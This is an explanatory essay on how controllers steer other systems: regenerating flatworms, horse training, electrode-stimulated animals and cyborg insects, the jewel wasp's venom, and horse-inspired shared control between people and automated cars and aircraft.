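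However, the test doesn't distinguish changing a goal from falsifying an input. Putting an ice pack on the sensor requires no more knowledge of the heater than turning the dial, and it gives the same control over the room's temperature. Levin requires a persuadable agent to understand arguments and not merely react to signals, but a person can understand an argument and still act on a false premise in it. The axis therefore measures how easily a controller can influence a system, but it doesn't show whether the system's goal has changed.

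### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment, provide striking evidence for rewritable goals. Regrowth stops when the worm has the right anatomy, so biologists can describe that anatomy as a reference value, which they call the "target morphology". *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to change this target without altering the worms' genes.

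Researchers cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* worms and put the trunks in octanol for two to three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions, and it washes out of the tissue within about a day. After three weeks, the researchers counted the heads on each worm and cut the worms again. They let some regrow in plain water and gave others either a second dose of octanol or SCH-28080, a drug that raises the voltage across cell membranes.

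| Worms | Treatment after cutting | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | Nearly 600 | 25% grew two heads, 72% looked normal |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |
| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% grew two heads |

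The result for two-headed worms in plain water looks very much like a change of goal. Cutting the worm is like the draught, and the worm restores both heads just as the thermostat restores the new temperature. The researchers did not have to specify where any nerve or eye should go, and they could repeat the cuts for months. *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration* (2010) had already found that the second head returned in later rounds of cutting without further treatment.

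The 2017 study newly found that the normal-looking worms had changed too. Their tissues, stem cells and the genes the team checked resembled those of untreated worms, but a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the ones that later grew two heads had a head-like electrical state in their tails. The dye reached only the outermost layers of cells, so the team could not tell what was happening deeper. SCH-28080 gives stronger evidence that voltage matters, because the worms it returned to one head stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting, while all 102 controls kept two.

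Octanol, however, gives less control than a hand on a dial. The researchers could not choose which worms would grow two heads, and two pieces of the same worm could turn out differently. The comparison also fits the normal-looking worms badly, because their reference value would have to be something like a one-in-four chance of a second head. Durant and colleagues propose that a signal from the head normally keeps head-building and tail-building from competing at the rear wound. In this model, octanol interrupts the signal and the altered tail stops it from returning, so the normal-looking worms have lost some of their control over regrowth but have not acquired a new goal.

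Genes also play a part. According to the review *An insight into planarian regeneration*, the Wnt signalling pathway is the key regulator of which end becomes the head, and silencing one of its genes, β-catenin-1, makes worms grow heads at any wound. Voltage may act before this pathway. In *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals* (2019), Durant, Bischof and colleagues used a drug to lower the voltage across cell membranes at the wound during the first three hours after cutting. Gene activity had changed by the sixth hour, and worms grew two heads even though the drug had washed out. The 2017 team argued that existing Wnt models could not explain why the change persists through later cuts.

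Two-headed worms occasionally appear without treatment, which has led to a dispute over a related claim about space travel. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* cited four such worms from one untreated culture of a different species. The reply, *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, pointed to 17 years of observations of *Dugesia japonica* and argued that the result would be a fluke only if the natural rate were about 1 in 15. Chance is a much less likely explanation for octanol's 25%. *A Novel Biological Activity of Praziquantel Requiring Voltage-Operated Ca2+ Channel β Subunits* used another drug to produce two-headed worms of the same species, and of the more than 1,000 fragments that regrew without the drug, none had its head or tail at the wrong end.

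The persistence may not extend to other flatworms. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* reports that none of the descendants of six two-headed microscopic flatworms had two heads. In those animals, the second head apparently changed one body without lasting effect on the plan from which later bodies grew.

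## How trained and stimulated animals are steered

Octanol changes what a flatworm regrows by soaking into its tissues, but a rider has no comparable access to a horse. The horse has to learn what a squeeze of the leg or a pull on the rein means before the rider can use it to steer. Other methods act on the animal's body more directly. Neuroscientists have put electrodes in the brains of cats and rats, engineers have fitted beetles and cockroaches with electrodes, and one species of wasp does something similar with venom. All these methods leave the animal to move its own legs, but they differ in how much else they leave intact.

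### Pressure, release and lighter cues

Most riding cues begin as a mild discomfort that the horse can end. The rider squeezes with both legs, the horse tries something, and when it steps forward the rider stops squeezing. This release rewards the horse, making it more likely to step forward next time. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less likely. The International Society for Equitation Science's *ISES 10 training principles* tell trainers to remove the pressure as soon as the correct response begins, and describe delays as ineffective and unethical.

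The timing of the release matters because the horse learns to repeat whatever it was doing when the pressure stopped. According to a 2026 Practical Horseman article, a rider who keeps squeezing while the horse walks forward gives it no sign that walking was right. If the rider's legs relax only when the horse halts, it learns to answer leg pressure by stopping. The article's writer once tried out a mare that may have learned this. The mare would trot a little and slow down, while the owner's coach called for more leg pressure.

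Once the horse responds reliably to pressure, the trainer adds a lighter signal before it, brushing the horse with the calf, then squeezing, then releasing. A horse that moves at the brush avoids the squeeze, and soon the brush is enough. The International Society for Equitation Science also says each signal should have only one meaning, and advises riders never to give signals for different responses at once. It asks them to time their signals to the movement of the horse's limbs. This timing makes sense if the horse has to help make the adjustment, since a hoof bearing weight can't step sideways until the horse lifts it.

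### Self-carriage

When a rider cues a well-trained horse to trot, it keeps trotting until it gets another cue. Trainers call this self-carriage. The term applies to gait, tempo, stride length, direction, head and neck carriage, and body posture. A rider who has to repeat the cue at every stride is doing work that the horse could do.

In the interview *Andrew McLean* (Hector, 2024), the Australian horse trainer of that name recommends a simple test in which the rider releases the reins for two strides. The horse should keep its speed, line and outline (the shape in which it carries itself). If any of these changes, the rider had been holding the horse in place. McLean compares such a rider to someone who claims to have trained a bird to perch on their arm but never lets go of its wings.

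The Fédération Equestre Internationale, which governs international horse sport, is considering a Grand Prix section in which riders would trot on a long rein, as its dressage director described in March 2026. According to Practical Horseman, the horse would have to keep its rhythm and balance, and the section would also show whether it stretches its neck. This differs slightly from McLean's test, which requires the horse's outline to stay the same. Roly Owers, who runs the charity World Horse Welfare, welcomed the plan but doubted that one brief section was enough. He also objected that dressage rules encourage constant contact with the bit, which conflicts with teaching a horse by releasing pressure.

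The society tells riders not to maintain a response by "relentless signaling", or nagging. It warns that a lack of self-carriage can promote "hyper-reactive responses" and compromise welfare. The trainer Andy Booth explained to Practical Horseman that if nothing the horse does ends the pressure, it can try harder, try something new such as bucking, or give up. A horse that has given up may look merely lazy to its rider. McLean also links the chronic stress of horses without self-carriage to gut, immune and reproductive disorders, but he gives no data for this in his interview.

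### What rein tension can show

The measurements cover much less than these claims do. *Voluntary Rein Tension in Horses When Moving Unridden in a Dressage Frame* (2019) compared 13 horses with and without a rider. Peak tension averaged 24.0 newtons (about the weight of 2.4 kilograms) with a rider and 7.5 newtons (0.8 kilograms) when the horses set the tension themselves. All but one horse had significantly lower tension without a rider. However, horses that pulled harder alone also tended to pull harder under a rider (a correlation of 0.70), so differences in what the horses did alone statistically account for about half the variation in the ridden test.

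*Bit type exerts an influence on self-controlled rein tension in unridden horses* (2020) found a similar gap. Rein tension in its unridden horses rarely exceeded 22.5 newtons at a walk or 20 at a trot, while studies of ridden horses had recorded peaks of 50 newtons or more. One likely reason is that the rider's body moves with the horse and tugs on the reins, even when the rider tries to keep a steady hand. If so, some of the tension is not a command, and the horse has to tell the commands from the rest.

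High rein tension does not by itself show that a horse is suffering. *The use of a rein tension device to compare different training methods* (2018) notes that reported tensions range from 2 to 104 newtons and that the optimum is unclear. It also cites a test in which young horses with no experience of reins pulled with up to 40 newtons to reach food. These horses could end the tension whenever they liked, but a ridden horse can't, because the rider holds the reins.

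The evidence closest to the society's claim comes from *Rein Tension Signals Elicit Different Behavioral Responses* (2021), which tested unridden horses standing still. Those that responded quickly had the lowest rein tension. Movements of the head, neck and mouth, which trainers often take as signs of conflict or discomfort, became more common as the signal grew stronger and lasted longer, and were more common with a bitted bridle than with a halter. This fits the idea that a prompt release is easier on the horse. But a horse that pushes its head forward also adds to the tension, and one whose attention is elsewhere takes longer to respond, so the cause may run in both directions. Tests on stationary horses also cannot show self-carriage, much less the long-term illnesses that McLean has in mind.

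### A speed control in the midbrain

A rider's cue has to pass through the horse's senses and whatever it has learned. Shik, Severin and Orlovskii (1966), in *Control of walking and running by means of electric stimulation*, avoided both by stimulating the midbrain of decerebrate cats, whose forebrains had been surgically disconnected. *Integration of Descending Command Systems for the Generation of Context-Specific Locomotor Behaviors* (2017), a review, recounts that the cats went from walking to running to galloping as the current increased. Physiologists named the area the mesencephalic locomotor region and have since found it in all vertebrates.

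The current excites a region of the midbrain, which excites neurons in the lower brainstem, which in turn excite networks in the spinal cord called central pattern generators (Kiehn and Dougherty, 2013, *Locomotion*). These networks set most of the timing of the muscles, and the current contains no instructions for individual muscles. Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown had shown that a cat's hind legs could still bend and stretch in alternation after he cut its spinal cord and removed the sensory input. Kiehn and Dougherty liken the midbrain pathway to a volume control. The experimenter changes a single setting, whereas a rider with total control would have to command every muscle.

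Stimulation that makes an animal walk also affects the rest of its body. In *Activation of Brainstem Neurons During Mesencephalic Locomotor Region-Evoked Locomotion in the Cat*, Opris, Dai and colleagues (2019) kept four decerebrate cats walking for 2.5 to 5.5 hours with currents of 50 to 160 microamps. In three of the cats the walking was "fictive", meaning that a drug had paralysed the muscles and the team read the rhythm of the steps from the nerves. Stimulation always raised blood pressure, most of all at the points that produced the best walking. A stain for recently active neurons also showed activity in the brainstem's centres for balance, circulation and breathing.

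Blood pressure rose even in paralysed cats, so muscle exertion cannot have been the only cause. *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* (Noga and Whelan, 2022) similarly describes the region as priming the heart and lungs. This partly answers Grace's question of how a horse could know what an adjustment is for. The horse may not need to know this to supply oxygen for a gallop, because the same midbrain command that starts its legs also prepares its circulation.

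Later experiments studied the region's groups of cells separately using optogenetics, a method that makes selected neurons respond to light. The pedunculopontine nucleus controls slow exploration and the cuneiform nucleus supports all speeds, according to *Targeted activation of midbrain neurons restores locomotor function in mouse models* (2022). *Computational modeling of brainstem circuits controlling locomotor frequency and gait* (2019) bases its model on two sets of experiments in which activating excitatory neurons in the cuneiform nucleus on one side of the brain was enough to produce a walk, trot, gallop or bound, depending on the speed. Other neurons, in the lower brainstem, handle braking and turning. Activating them on both sides stops a mouse, and activating them on one side makes it brake and turn.

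If speed and direction have separate controls, an animal whose speed is being controlled should still be able to steer itself. Van der Zouwen, Boutin and colleagues (2021), in *Freely Behaving Mice Can Brake and Turn During Optogenetic Stimulation*, tested this with five mice in an arena 40 centimetres square. They stimulated the cuneiform nucleus with light for ten seconds at a time, and brighter light made the mice run faster. When a mouse came to a corner, it slowed down, turned about 90 degrees and sped up again, with the light still on. Mice that entered a corner faster braked more. In a narrow corridor, their footfalls and joint angles resembled those of ordinary running, although they took quicker steps.

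The experimenters therefore controlled how fast the mouse ran in the open, and the mouse dealt with the walls. A decerebrate cat can gallop, but it has lost much of the ability to deal with obstacles and probably couldn't hop over a log. Kiehn and Dougherty report that walking over ordinary ground doesn't require the cerebral cortex but avoiding an obstacle does. Opris and colleagues' treadmill cats also needed a sling to support their hindquarters.

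### Rats guided by reward

In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002) also put electrodes in the brain, but used them to train the animal. The patent application by Chapin, Talwar and colleagues (2003), *Method and Apparatus for Guiding Movement of a Freely Roaming Animal*, describes the equipment. Each rat had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system, and in the areas that process touch from the left and right whiskers. It wore a 28-gram backpack with a radio receiver, and an operator could send signals to it from a laptop up to 500 metres away.

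The rats learned to run through a figure-of-eight maze. To cue a turn, the operator stimulated one of the brain's whisker areas, which felt to the rat like a light touch on the face. The operator then rewarded a correct turn with a burst of stimulation to the forebrain bundle. The method resembles horse training, except that the correct response brings pleasure rather than relief from discomfort. After ten sessions, the rats could move into open spaces. They turned immediately on cue, averaged 0.3 metres a second, and kept going for up to an hour, the longest period the team tested.

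Accounts differ on which way the rats turned. Chapin and colleagues explain that a rat turns away from a touch as if to avoid a barrier, while Science News' *Rescue Rat* describes five rats that turned towards it. The direction matters because turning away could build on something rats already do, while turning towards the touch would depend more on learning through reward.

The operator chose the route and supplied the reward, but the rat worked out how to climb a ladder, cross a narrow ledge, go down steps and pass through a hoop. Harder obstacles took more stimulation, and one rat needed two rounds of dense pulses before it would go down a 70-degree ramp. According to innovations report's *Here come the Ratbots*, even continuous stimulation couldn't make a rat jump from a dangerous height, much as a guide dog may refuse an unsafe command. Talwar said the rats "work with their instincts."

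The rats kept their balance and agility, but their fear of open spaces no longer determined where they went. Chapin and colleagues guided them across brightly lit open areas, which rats normally avoid, probably because predators can see them there. They also describe the reward as relatively non-satiating, so a rat may keep seeking it past the point where it would have had enough food.

Talwar cited the rats' normal lifespans, and their normal behavior when the backpack was off, as evidence that they were otherwise well. This counts against permanent harm but doesn't measure stress during the work. Robin Murphy, who builds rescue robots, questioned whether a reward in the brain would keep a rat on task among the distractions of a disaster site, and how anyone could guide it once it was out of sight.

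### Insects with electrodes

Engineers who build "cyborg insects" usually stimulate the insect's sense organs. A current in the left antenna makes a beetle or cockroach turn right, as though it had touched an obstacle on its left. They drive the insect forward by stimulating a beetle's wing cases or a cockroach's cerci, a pair of sensory organs at the rear of the body. The insect doesn't need training because it already responds to such signals.

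Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, put a darkling beetle about 3 centimetres long inside a feedback loop. Cameras tracked the beetle, and a computer calculated the angle θ between its heading and the next target on a curved path. If θ was 25 degrees or less, the computer stimulated the wing cases. For larger errors it stimulated an antenna at a frequency of

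f = 0.5θ

with *f* in hertz and θ in degrees. An error of 60 degrees therefore called for 30 pulses a second, within a working range of 10 to 40. The computer chose only the direction and the timing of each push forward, and the beetle moved its own six legs. It reached the end of the course, 85 centimetres from the start, in 73% of trials, with a tracking error of 12 millimetres.

The main difficulty is that the insects respond less and less to repeated stimulation. Le and colleagues mention two common explanations. The contact between the electrode and the tissue may deteriorate, or the insect may habituate, learning to ignore a repeated signal. They replaced the usual continuous 400-millisecond train of pulses with four 100-millisecond bursts, separated by 50-millisecond pauses. The beetles turned 52% further, and their turns shrank about 30% more slowly with repetition. The figures for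 continuous stimulation came from earlier data, so differences between the experiments may explain part of the improvement. The review *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* (2026) describes another remedy. Alternating stimulation between a cockroach's antennae and its cerci made over 100 commands effective.

The pauses between bursts come at fixed times whatever the beetle does, so unlike the release in horse training, they can't teach it that it has turned correctly. If habituation is the cause, the loss of control may even be a sign of health, because an insect that keeps feeling an obstacle and never meets one has good reason to stop turning. A beetle that turned just as sharply at the hundredth pulse would have lost the useful ability to ignore a repeated false signal.

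Carrying the control equipment can hinder an animal more than the commands do. In *Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains*, Kai, Le and colleagues (2026) let Madagascar hissing cockroaches walk freely up to a shutter with an 8-millimetre gap beneath it. The cockroaches were taller than the gap, so they had to lift the shutter to get through. Intact cockroaches succeeded in 95% of attempts, and those with a controller and battery inside the abdomen succeeded in 90%. Cockroaches carrying the same electronics on their backs succeeded in only 15%. The backpack hit the shutter, and many of the insects got stuck.

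In a separate navigation test, the team's program guided the implanted cockroaches to a target with a success rate of 90.9%. The implant preserved the rounded body that lets a cockroach squeeze through gaps, and the team tied conductive fibres to the antennae so the insects could still feel their way with them. The gap test had only five cockroaches in each group, and squeezing under a shutter doesn't show how well an insect feeds or how long it lives with electronics filling part of its abdomen.

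Steering can also change what the insect does later. In *Cercus Electric Stimulation Enables Cockroach with Trajectory Control and Spatial Cognition Training*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly stimulated one cercus to turn cockroaches in a T-shaped maze. After five consecutive sessions, the cockroaches had come to prefer one arm of the maze. The baseline problem in Grace's definition therefore arises in practice, because how the cockroach would behave without steering now depends partly on how it was steered before.

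### A cockroach that no longer starts walking

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, needs a live cockroach in its burrow as food for its larva. *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?* (2017) points out that a wasp that paralysed its prey would have to carry an animal larger than itself. The wasp instead leaves the cockroach able to walk but with very little inclination to.

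*Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp* (2014) describes how the wasp stings a cockroach twice. The first sting, in the thorax, paralyses the cockroach's front legs for three to five minutes, which gives the wasp time to push its stinger through the neck and into the head. After the second sting, the cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour. For the next three to seven days, it can't start walking or keep walking on its own, according to *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* (2010). The wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow, lays an egg on its leg, and seals the entrance. When the larva hatches, it feeds on the living cockroach.

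The wasp decides when and where the cockroach walks, but circuits in the cockroach's thorax generate the pattern of walking, as the review *Mind Control* (2018) explains. The wasp aims its sting to the brain at the central complex, which helps regulate when an insect walks. *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking* (2020) cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of this structure started cockroaches walking, while injections of the anaesthetic procaine reduced spontaneous walking. The venom thus seems to do roughly the opposite of what Shik and colleagues' electrode did, by reducing the drive to walk while leaving the walking circuits intact.

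*Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* (2023) reports that a stung cockroach can still fly, swim and turn itself over when it lands on its back. But a disturbance that would normally make it run startles it only briefly, if at all. Its legs support the wasp's pull on the antenna, and the walk serves the wasp's goal, so the arrangement meets the second and third of Grace's conditions. It fails the first, because an unstung cockroach would have run away.

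### Whether intact movement shows intact functioning

A film of the mice's joints would show almost nothing unusual, and a film of the cockroach on its way to the burrow might not show much more. An observer has to change the circumstances to find out what control has taken away. When left alone, the rat goes back to ordinary life, while the stung cockroach mostly stays where it is. The mouse brakes for a wall, but the stung cockroach fails to run from a threat.

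McLean's release of the reins is a test of this kind, but it tests training more than welfare. A horse that has given up resisting might pass by plodding on in the same line and outline for two strides, while a lively, healthy but untrained young horse would fail. An observer trying to identify the horse that has given up would have to look for something it ought to do unprompted, such as shying at a sudden noise or investigating a bucket.

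Stress is harder to detect because healthy animals show many of the same signs during effort. Blood pressure rose in Opris and colleagues' cats as part of the normal preparation for walking, but the same rise in a horse standing in its stable could mean that it was afraid. The most useful comparison is therefore between the same animal doing the same thing with and without the controller. The 2019 rein study and van der Zouwen and colleagues both made such comparisons, but they measured rein tension and movement, which are not direct measures of stress.

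How much an animal's loss of initiative hinders its controller depends on what the controller wants. The wasp needs the cockroach to walk a short distance and then stay put, so an animal that doesn't flee or start moving on its own suits it well. A rider, however, needs the horse to notice a hole in the road and step around it without a cue. A horse in the cockroach's condition would be very easy to lead, but its rider would have to watch every step of the journey.

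## How a person and an automated vehicle share control

A rider whose horse steps around holes without being told to can attend to other things. In the NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed cars and aircraft that would give their operators the same freedom. They ask the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded, unfamiliar park while late for an appointment. You can't steer and read a map at the same time, so you have to keep stopping. On a horse you could read the map, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and you can feel what it is doing through the saddle and reins. The H stands for both "horse" and "haptic", which means relating to touch and force.

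Airliners could already fly most of a route automatically, but pilots often couldn't tell what the automation was doing. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, trace part of the problem to three separate sets of controls: a stick for manual flight, a panel for the autopilot's heading, height and speed, and a keypad for programming a route. The crew of American Airlines flight 965 mistakenly entered a waypoint unrelated to their route before the plane crashed near Cali, Colombia. The H-mode, a working version of the horse-and-rider metaphor, puts all three kinds of control on one stick and a speed lever, so a pilot can choose a destination by pointing the aircraft at it.

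Flemisch and colleagues did not want a vehicle with a horse's temperament. They also warned that a vehicle without enough intelligence and reliability could "go lame" or buck.

### Tight, loose and secured rein

A rider using a tight rein directs the horse closely, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse chooses more of its own movements while the rider does something else, such as roping a calf, but the rider can still correct the horse or take a tighter hold. Flemisch and colleagues suggested that tight and loose rein may be the ends of a continuum.

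In a car on a tight rein, the driver steers and the automation adds light forces that help keep the car in its lane. On a loose rein, the automation pushes much harder and does most of the driving, while the driver adds a little force in curves or to accelerate. An early lane-keeping system worked on a similar principle. It supplied about 80% of the force needed to stay on the road and left the rest to the driver, who therefore had to stay involved (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008, *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*).

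Later work added the secured rein, which lets the driver hand over the driving for a time and take it back, for example when the automation reaches its limits. *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) matches the tight rein to assisted driving, the loose rein to partially automated driving and the secured rein to highly automated driving. In partially automated driving, the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. The 2008 study called the loose rein "highly automated", so its results under that name come from drivers who still had to help steer.

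The driver can intervene in all three modes. On a loose or secured rein, much of the driver's control is reserve power, the ability to interfere at will, whether or not the driver uses it.

### What passes through the stick

Motors in the H-mode's stick let the automation move it, just as the pilot can, and each can detect how hard the other is pushing. The stick's output goes to an inner control loop that keeps the aircraft stable. Goodrich and colleagues compare this loop to a horse's hindbrain and spinal cord. The stick sets a reference value for the loop, like a thermostat's dial. The pilot chooses a flight path, and the loop calculates how to move the control surfaces.

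On a loose rein, the pilot can also change the automation's targets. If the aircraft is following another one, pressing on the speed lever changes the gap the automation tries to keep. During an automatic landing, light pressure on the stick moves the aircraft's aiming point on the runway. The automation accepts only changes it calculates to be safe, and the stick feels heavier as the pilot approaches a limit.

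The automation also passes information to the pilot, who can feel each of its commands by resting a hand lightly on the stick. The designers added vibrations for danger and a small set of signals for "yes", "no", a stronger "no", "I am unsure" and "I want your attention". *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* reports that the system remained useful in a moving simulator with turbulence, where shaking might have masked these signals.

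### Averaging two intentions

When a driver and a machine push the same stick in different directions, it settles where their forces cancel. Suppose that each pulls like a spring towards its preferred steering angle, the driver with stiffness k_human and the machine with stiffness k_machine. The stick then rests at the angle *u* for which

k_human·(u_human − u) + k_machine·(u_machine − u) = 0

Solving for *u* gives the formula for blending:

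u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine, where α = k_machine/(k_human + k_machine)

The machine's share of control, α, ranges from 0 (the driver has sole control) to 1 (the machine does). If the driver's input is 4 degrees left, the machine's is 8 degrees left and α is 0.25, the vehicle steers 5 degrees left. The looser the rein, the higher the α. Gripping the stick more firmly increases k_human, which reduces α. Engineers can also apply the formula in software, without a shared stick.

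Blending can fail when there are two good options with a bad one between them. Suppose that a vehicle must steer at least 10 degrees to either side to miss an obstacle straight ahead. The driver chooses 15 degrees left and the machine 15 degrees right. Counting left as negative, the result is

u = (1 − α)·(−15) + α·15 = −15 + 30α

With α = 0.5, the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle, and it hits the obstacle at any other α between 1/6 and 5/6, although each plan would have been safe by itself. If both plans had been to turn left, every blend would have been safe, because any angle between two sharp enough left turns is also sharp enough.

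A shared stick at least lets the driver feel the disagreement and give way. If software blends the two inputs instead, the driver may not notice the disagreement until the car fails to go where they steered. Flemisch and colleagues considered giving the controls a "teeter-totter" characteristic, so that control would tip to one side like a seesaw and the person and the machine would find it hard to contribute equally. This would suit the obstacle case, where the car has to follow one of the two plans.

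### Settling a disagreement

Designers of the H-mode call the process of resolving conflicting intentions arbitration. Heesen, Kelsch and colleagues (2010), in *Haptisch-multimodale Interaktion für hochautomatisierte, kooperative Fahrzeugführung bei Fahrstreifenwechsel-, Brems- und Ausweichmanövern*, make it depend on urgency. Their prototype measures urgency by the time left before the car would hit the vehicle in front:

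- Low urgency starts at about the point where drivers normally decide to change lanes.
- Medium urgency starts when a distracted driver would have just enough time to react.
- High urgency starts when even an attentive driver would have to act at once.
- At maximum urgency, the automation acts immediately.

The team described the horse metaphor to six people and asked what they would expect such a car to do. At low urgency on a tight rein, nobody expected the car to intervene. On a loose rein, five expected it to change lanes by itself at low urgency or on the border between low and medium. If the driver still hadn't reacted at high urgency, five expected the car to intervene on a tight rein and all six on a loose rein. However, three expected the loose-rein car to brake and three expected it to swerve. The metaphor gave them similar ideas about when the car should act, but not about what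 it should do. A driver who expects the car to brake might well steer against it when it swerves.

In the aircraft version, the automation pushes the stick away from a serious hazard. If the pilot does nothing, this push redirects the aircraft. If the pilot pushes back and has clearly understood the hazard, the automation can resist less or stop resisting. Goodrich and colleagues include this rule because the automation may have incomplete information about the situation. In 2006 they considered it far from feasible for a vehicle to distinguish, in general, a harmless empty bag from a dangerous chunk of concrete. The rule lets the pilot override such a mistake, but it also lets a pilot who misjudges a real hazard fly into it.

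### Changing as little as possible

A minimal-intervention safety filter doesn't average two plans. It leaves an agent's action alone if the action satisfies a safety condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does:

choose *u* to minimise |u − u_agent|, subject to the safety condition

The agent here can be a human driver or an automated one. Suppose a vehicle *h* metres from a wall may approach it at no more than 0.5*h* metres a second. The filter then allows the lower of the agent's chosen speed and 0.5*h*. The table shows what happens when an agent keeps choosing 4 metres a second.

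| Distance from wall | Speed limit | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 8 m | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 6 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

At 10 metres the filter changes nothing. By contrast, blending the agent's choice equally with a machine that wanted to stop would halve the speed to 2 metres a second, even though 4 was safe. Inside 8 metres the filter keeps the vehicle at the limit, so the distance shrinks as

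h(t) = 8·e^(−0.5t)

where *t* is the time in seconds since the vehicle was 8 metres away. The distance halves about every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero.

That guarantee depends on the filter's model of the vehicle. To follow the limit from 8 metres, the vehicle has to slow down at 2 metres per second squared. On ice it might manage only 0.8. It would then need 10 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 1.8 metres a second. Even on a dry road, a sensor that overstates the distance by 2 metres can cause a collision, because the filter still allows 1 metre a second when the vehicle reaches the wall.

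The safety condition can also be wrong. A driver trapped between the barriers of a railway crossing may need to drive through one of them. A filter that treats the barrier as a wall would hold the car on the tracks, and better sensors and brakes would make it do so more reliably. A filter cannot protect anything that its condition leaves out, such as a cyclist beside the car.

Even with a correct model and condition, a filter can keep a vehicle from hitting a wall but can't plan a route around it. In the earlier obstacle example, it would change a steering input of 1 degree left to 10 degrees left, and 1 degree right to 10 degrees right. This avoids the blending failure, but a slight tremor in the driver's hand could determine which way the car swerves. If the agent learns from experience, frequent corrections may also change what it learns to do.

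Some modern aircraft have a related system called flight envelope protection, which modifies the pilot's inputs to keep the aircraft within its limits. In *Flying by Feeling*, Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues warn that overruling pilots can confuse them about what the system is doing, even when it gives visual or auditory alerts. They recommend letting pilots feel the protection through the control device. But the type of signal matters. One design that used asymmetric vibrations to indicate the limits did not measurably improve pilots' performance in their first emergency, though it may have helped them learn.

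### Tests with drivers

The 2008 study tested the rein modes with ten people in a moving driving simulator at the German Aerospace Center. They used a motorised sidestick to drive a winding 3.5-kilometre track with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Each person drove manually, on a tight rein, on a loose rein and with full automation, which let them take their hands off the stick. In some runs they also did a visual search task on a separate screen.

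The participants completed more search tasks at each higher level of automation, from an average of 6.6 when driving manually to 35.2 with full automation. They also reported less effort, and the car kept closer to the centre of its lane. One participant had trouble with how much authority the automation had in the loose-rein mode, which raised that mode's average frustration score. Participants rated full automation highly before anything went wrong.

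Herzberger and colleagues later tested steering wheel gestures as a different way of giving instructions. Their 26 participants either pushed and twisted the wheel or swiped a finger along it to request manoeuvres such as a lane change, much as a rider signals a horse to canter. The automation then carried out the manoeuvre, which the driver could cancel with a gesture in the opposite direction. In every condition, more than 75% of situations ended as they should have.

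Partial automation caused the most trouble because drivers used the same wheel to steer and to signal, which broke the horse trainers' rule that each signal should have one meaning. If they pushed too gently, the car sometimes drifted into the next lane without registering a request to change lanes. The system could also register a steadying hand as part of a swipe. At higher levels of automation, turning the wheel no longer steered the car directly, and participants preferred the push-and-twist gestures to manual driving. Overall, they preferred either manual or highly automated driving to partial automation.

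### Taking back control

Those preferences become a problem if the automation fails. At the end of the 2008 study, the automation failed in a curve and a sound warned the driver to take over. All five people using full automation left the road, while all five on a loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane.

The researchers called these data preliminary, and they cover only ten people. Still, if both modes had been equally risky, there would have been only a 1 in 252 chance that the five drivers who left the road were exactly the five using full automation. Speed is unlikely to explain the result, since the fully automated car had generally driven more slowly. It is less clear how much attention contributed to the difference. Drivers on a loose rein already had to push the stick in curves, while those using full automation may have had to find it first.

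Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, tested whether people notice an unannounced failure. Their system holds the aircraft on a straight section of the route but gives up control before each turn. The pilot steers through the turn, points the aircraft along the next section and pulls a trigger to hand control back. The researchers did not let the system fly a whole programmed route, so that the pilot had to take part at regular intervals. Because people easily forget to do something later, the system also prompts the pilot before each turn.

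Twenty-four general aviation pilots flew a desktop simulator manually, with the new system, and with full automation, while they did sums and watched for dots on a screen. In one run the automation switched off without warning. Pilots using the new system took 26 seconds on average to notice, compared with 117 seconds under full automation. The times under full automation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 117 seconds, and the comparison covers only 16 runs. Pilots using the new system also had an advantage, because they discovered the failure when they tried to hand over control after a turn and couldn't. Under full automation, the aircraft kept circling until the pilot noticed.

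It is therefore uncertain whether the new system made pilots more aware of the flight in general. Pilots correctly answered 149 of 224 questions about the situation with the new system and 138 of 224 with full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did feel better informed about their progress along the route. For flying alone, 15 of the 24 pilots preferred the new system, six preferred full automation and three preferred manual control.

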